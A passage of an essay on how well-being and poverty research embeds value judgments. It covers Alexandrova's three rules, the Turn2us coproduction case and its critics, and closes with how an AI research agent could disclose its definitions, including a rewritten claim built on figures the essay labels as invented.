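"Objective" often means free of values. No mixed claim can meet that standard, because its definition rests on a value judgment. But the word has other meanings, at least twenty by one count. Research can be objective in the sense that it describes things as they are, regardless of who is looking. For well-being, this would require something stable enough to compare across societies, and there may be no such thing. Research can also be objective if scientists keep their wishes out of the results. Mixed claims can meet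 that standard through impartial testing, but an impartial test can still use a definition that the people being studied would reject.

Alexandrova therefore looks at how researchers arrive at their definitions. Research is procedurally objective if the process is open, legitimate and hard for any person or group to hijack. People can trust such a process without liking the outcome, just as they can trust an election that their side lost.

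She wants this process to prevent imposition and inattention. Imposition is when scientists use a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For instance, some economists have proposed judging a nation's well-being by its balance of positive and negative emotions, but citizens who also care about justice or mutual trust could object. Inattention is when scientists don't notice that they are making a value judgment. For example, a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant Alexandrova had talked to, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

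### Three rules

Alexandrova proposes three rules:

1. Bring the value presuppositions of methods and measures into the open.
2. Check whether the finding holds for people who disagree about those values.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

Stating a value presupposition may take only a sentence in the methods section, such as "we assume that well-being consists in a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions". It is harder when the researchers have no view to state. Some indexes of child well-being combine infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Their makers say these statistics only indicate child well-being, and usually don't say what child well-being is. Alexandrova thinks they should, at least in outline. She also wants researchers to acknowledge that other definitions exist, and that choosing between them is partly a matter of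 values, not only convenience.

If a finding holds on every definition that people seriously defend, researchers can stop after the second rule. Findings that use good measures of child well-being may pass this test, because those measures cover conditions that help children become happier, healthier and better connected adults, which nearly every theory counts as good. The effect of income on well-being doesn't pass, since it depends on whether researchers ask people about their feelings or about their life as a whole.

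Alexandrova objects to testing every definition because somebody has to judge which ones to include, and this objection also applies to the second rule. Her own test covers only the major theories that "contemporary Western community entertains". The objection is weaker here because she isn't trying to keep value judgments out of science. A critic can name a missing definition and ask for it to be tested.

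Alexandrova's model for consultation is an exercise that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published a draft list of the areas that make up national well-being and asked the public whether the list was complete, whether each area had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was right. The final measure included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova calls the measure clunky and inelegant but thinks it does a decent job of reflecting the variety of people's views.

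According to an interview article from CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, the programme used 41 headline indicators. Including nearly everything avoids disputes over what to leave out, but if life expectancy rises and life satisfaction falls, someone still has to weigh one against the other to judge whether the country is doing better.

Alexandrova would go further than a questionnaire and hold deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and discusses a question in small groups with a trained moderator. She would also include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, and the officials who will use it.

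Some economists think surveys of life satisfaction are already democratic enough, since people can judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova replies in the CRASSH interview that life satisfaction is a summary of how well you think you're doing, "not a summary of what you think matters". A family may rate its life 7 out of 10 and still think the government should track whether children can get to school.

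### Building a measure with a charity's clients

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, turn consultation into a method for building measures. They think researchers who use a thick concept can either treat the word as a technical term, make the value judgment themselves, or settle it through a legitimate political process. Treating the word as a technical term is fine for theoretical work far from any application, and researchers can make the value judgment themselves when a result holds under any definition. For research that will influence policy, Alexandrova and Fabian recommend the political process.

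Their version is coproduction, in which different groups share power and responsibility for defining a thick concept and developing its measures. The groups know different things, and the final measure should meet the demands of each as far as possible. People who live with hardship know most about what the concept should cover and what it is like to fill in the forms. Researchers know the theories and how to turn a concept into a scale. Staff who run services know which questions are practical.

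They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether it was helping its clients to thrive.

1. A survey in the charity's newsletter asked clients what thriving meant to them and what other people misunderstood about it. It received 1,550 responses.
2. A working group brought together equal numbers of people who had experienced sudden financial hardship, charity staff and academics. Members interviewed people from the other groups, 23 interviews in all.
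3. The academics looked for themes in the interviews, and the whole group debated and revised them until it agreed on a theory of thriving.
4. The charity's board commented on the theory, and a workshop added 12 more people with experience of hardship. They mostly changed the wording.
5. A second newsletter survey asked clients to endorse the result.

The project paid participants at the hourly rate of the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

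Turn2us had already found that existing measures didn't suit it, because capability surveys were too long for someone desperate for money and questions about subjective well-being hardly registered the effects of its help. But by the time of the article, the group had produced a theory and some possible questions, but no validated scale. Alexandrova and Fabian claim only that the case shows coproduction is possible. Nobody compared the resulting concept with one the academics would have written alone, so the case doesn't show that it is better. The changes at the workshop may have been small because people really agreed, or because it is hard to change a theory that a group has already finished.

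Coproduction can also make a measure technically worse. In health research, patients may say that an ability is crucial to their quality of life, and statisticians may drop the question about it because the answers don't fit the scale. Alexandrova and Fabian would let patients contest that decision and accept some loss of statistical quality. They concede that coproduction may not suit national statistics, and that organisations can use participation as public relations.

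### Who counts, and what if they disagree?

Alexandrova and Fabian define a stakeholder as anyone who foreseeably stands to gain or lose from the research, including the researchers. For the cash grant, stakeholders include the families who received it, families in the other districts, who may get a grant later, and arguably taxpayers.

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder thinks researchers should usually rely on the values of the whole democratic public instead, because adapting their choices to particular groups risks losing everyone else's trust. That seems right for a national poverty rate, which everybody uses, but it is less convincing for Turn2us, since the public has little stake in how a charity checks its own work.

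Gost (2023) is sympathetic to Alexandrova's conclusions but says in a master's thesis, *Representation-Affecting Claims*, that Alexandrova gives too little argument for the consultation rule. It isn't clear, for example, why researchers should consult members of the public when voters have already elected representatives. Gost answers that a definition can leave out interests that policymakers ought to consider, and scientists have no authority to decide which interests to ignore. The people affected have to take part to make sure their interests aren't left out, and they need the experts' information to work out what those interests are.

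An official poverty line has some democratic backing, so an agent that adopts one isn't simply imposing its own view. But a government that runs a cash programme has a reason to prefer a line that makes the programme look good.

The people consulted will disagree, and Alexandrova lets them choose their own rules for voting or reaching consensus. A critic could say that those rules are value judgments too, which was her reason for rejecting the idea that scientists should just use the community's own definition. She can accept this, because she claims that the outcome deserves some trust from people whose views are acceptable in a democracy and who got a hearing, even if they lost. People who never got a hearing don't have this reason to trust it.

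### Does consultation find the right definition?

A fair process can still choose a bad definition. If there are standards for ethical arguments, as Lewens holds, a group can weigh those arguments badly. People who have been poor for a long time may have learned to expect little, so a poverty line based on their expectations could be too low.

In Alexandrova's view, the legitimacy of the science of well-being depends on openness, inclusion and attention to conflicts between values. She doesn't claim that consultation finds the truth about well-being, and she says that consulting people doesn't commit anyone to the view that well-being is whatever they say it is. This is a weaker kind of objectivity than most people mean when they call a finding objective. It gives readers a reason to trust that nobody hid a definition from them, but they may still think the definition is wrong.

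Uwe Peters suggests that scientists choose their definitions before science begins. If so, science could be objective without the rules, and consultation would be a matter for politics. Peters also points out, as Holroyd reports, that Nagel said only that scientists *could* replace mixed claims with conditional ones, not that they should. But the choice of definitions would still need defending if it were made outside science. In Alexandrova's example, a scientist announces that happy workers are more productive. Employers may use the finding to get rid of miserable workers, whether or not choosing the definition counts as part of science.

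Holroyd combines the two approaches. An inclusive procedure would determine which definitions are worth studying, and scientists would still report their findings as conditionals. Readers would then see the definition and know that someone besides the researchers had considered it.

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, raises a different problem, which is that the concept people care about may not be one that anybody can measure precisely. The example is earthquakes. The Rossi-Forel scale sorted them into ten levels of intensity, using signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Citizens sent in reports, and scientists used them to map which places were dangerous. But the levels weren't evenly spaced, so nobody could add or subtract them. In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale that gives each earthquake one number,

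M = log₁₀(A / A₀),

where A is the largest movement that a seismograph records and A₀ is the movement that a standard small earthquake would cause at the same distance. A recording 1,000 times larger than the standard one has a magnitude of 3. Richter's scale and its successors let scientists compare earthquakes around the world, but they were of little use for predicting damage in a particular town. Seismologists have since revived intensity scales for that purpose.

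Ohnesorge concludes that scientists will often have to choose between a precise quantity and the concept that people care about, and that the projects with charities and health services haven't shown otherwise. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the revival of intensity scales suggests that a field can keep both. The objection also applies to some measures more than others. Averaging life satisfaction scores assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, which nobody has shown. Counting the households below a poverty line doesn't require that assumption, so the people concerned can help choose the line without making the count less precise. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that coproduction may sometimes lead to no measure at all.

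### What an AI researcher could do by itself

Much of this work is cheap for an AI researcher, but not all of it:

| Step | What an agent could do alone | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the values into the open | List rival definitions, name the one it used and say why | Pointing out definitions it missed |
| Check whether the finding survives | Run the analysis under each definition that the data allow | Judging which definitions to take seriously, and collecting missing data |
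| Consult | Ask its client before choosing, and summarise what people say | Choosing a definition and answering for it |

Listing definitions is probably the easiest step, because language models are trained on the literature in which people argue about them. Getting a model to do this unprompted is harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that training pushes models towards a single confident answer and penalises hedging. They suggest training models to detect when a question has several readings, and rewarding them for listing the options or asking which one the user means. Interfaces could show several readings side by side and let people switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives".

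The second step could follow a content-moderation system that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who wrote the policy. An agent studying the grant could likewise apply several definitions of poverty and stop to ask when the results differ. Where poverty dominance holds, it could skip asking where to draw the poverty line.

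The agent could report only that the definitions give different results, and withhold those results until someone has chosen a definition, so that the minister can't choose one based on the answer it gives.

The minister who commissioned the study can tell the agent what the study is for, but the agent has to consult the families to learn what they think poverty is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention experiments in which language models stand in for juries, but having a model answer for the families would defeat the purpose of consulting them about a poverty measure. The models that predicted life satisfaction from people's circumstances did worst for the least satisfied, and a simulated family can't complain about the result or take responsibility for it.

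### What reporting rules ask for

Reporting guidelines could make authors disclose their definitions, but those written for AI-assisted research mostly concern the AI. ELEVATE-GenAI, the guideline for health economics by Fleurence and colleagues, draws on 30 earlier frameworks, studies and guidelines. Authors who follow it are asked to report the AI model and its version, the wording of the prompts, settings such as the random seed, and how well the system handles typing errors and ambiguous phrasing. None of its ten domains seems to be specifically about how a study defines its own concepts, although a full account of a model's assumptions would include some definitions.

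The rule about prompts helps indirectly. If the published prompt was "Did the transfer reduce poverty?" and the paper uses a poverty line of 100 a month, readers can tell that the agent probably chose the line. An extra item could require the paper to state who chose the definition of each evaluative term, which alternatives the system tried, and what it found under them. CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, already includes a similar item on defining outcome measures completely. An agent could fill in the new item with boilerplate, but a reviewer could check the list of alternatives against the log.

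### Rewriting one claim

Suppose an agent has written "the transfer reduced poverty" about the cash grant. The figures below are invented, and the intervals assume random samples of 1,000 households with the grant and 1,000 without.

| A household is poor if it... | Without the grant | With the grant | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spends under 100 a month per person | 30% | 24% | −6 (−10 to −2) |
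| spends under 120 a month per person | 34% | 30% | −4 (−8 to 0) |
| spends under 60% of the median | 34% | 34.5% | +0.5 (−4 to +5) |
| lacks at least a third of a weighted list of necessities | 38% | 37% | −1 (−5 to +3) |

A better version of the claim would be:

> After two years, 24% of households with the grant spent less than 100 a month per person, the estimated cost of basic needs. Without the grant, an estimated 30% would have done so. Poverty in this sense was therefore 6 percentage points lower (95% interval 2 to 10). The share of households that spent less than 60% of the median did not clearly change, nor did the share that lacked several necessities at once. The survey did not cover whether children could get to school. An AI system chose the basic-needs definition because the survey file contained that poverty line, and nobody consulted the households.

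A headline could still be short, for example "Grant lifts families above the basic-needs line". Someone who thinks that being poor means falling behind one's neighbours can now see that the study found no clear improvement of that kind, because the interval for relative poverty includes both a fall of 4 points and a rise of 5. Readers learn from the last two sentences that the definition was a default that nobody had deliberated about.

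The new version still contains terms that need defining, such as "basic needs" and "household". Holroyd discusses David Ludwig's objection that defining terms never ends, because every definition uses words that themselves need defining. Holroyd answers that scientists can stop where people agree on what a word means. For the grant, few readers will argue about "household", but it would be worth adding a sentence on whether "spending" includes hospital bills.
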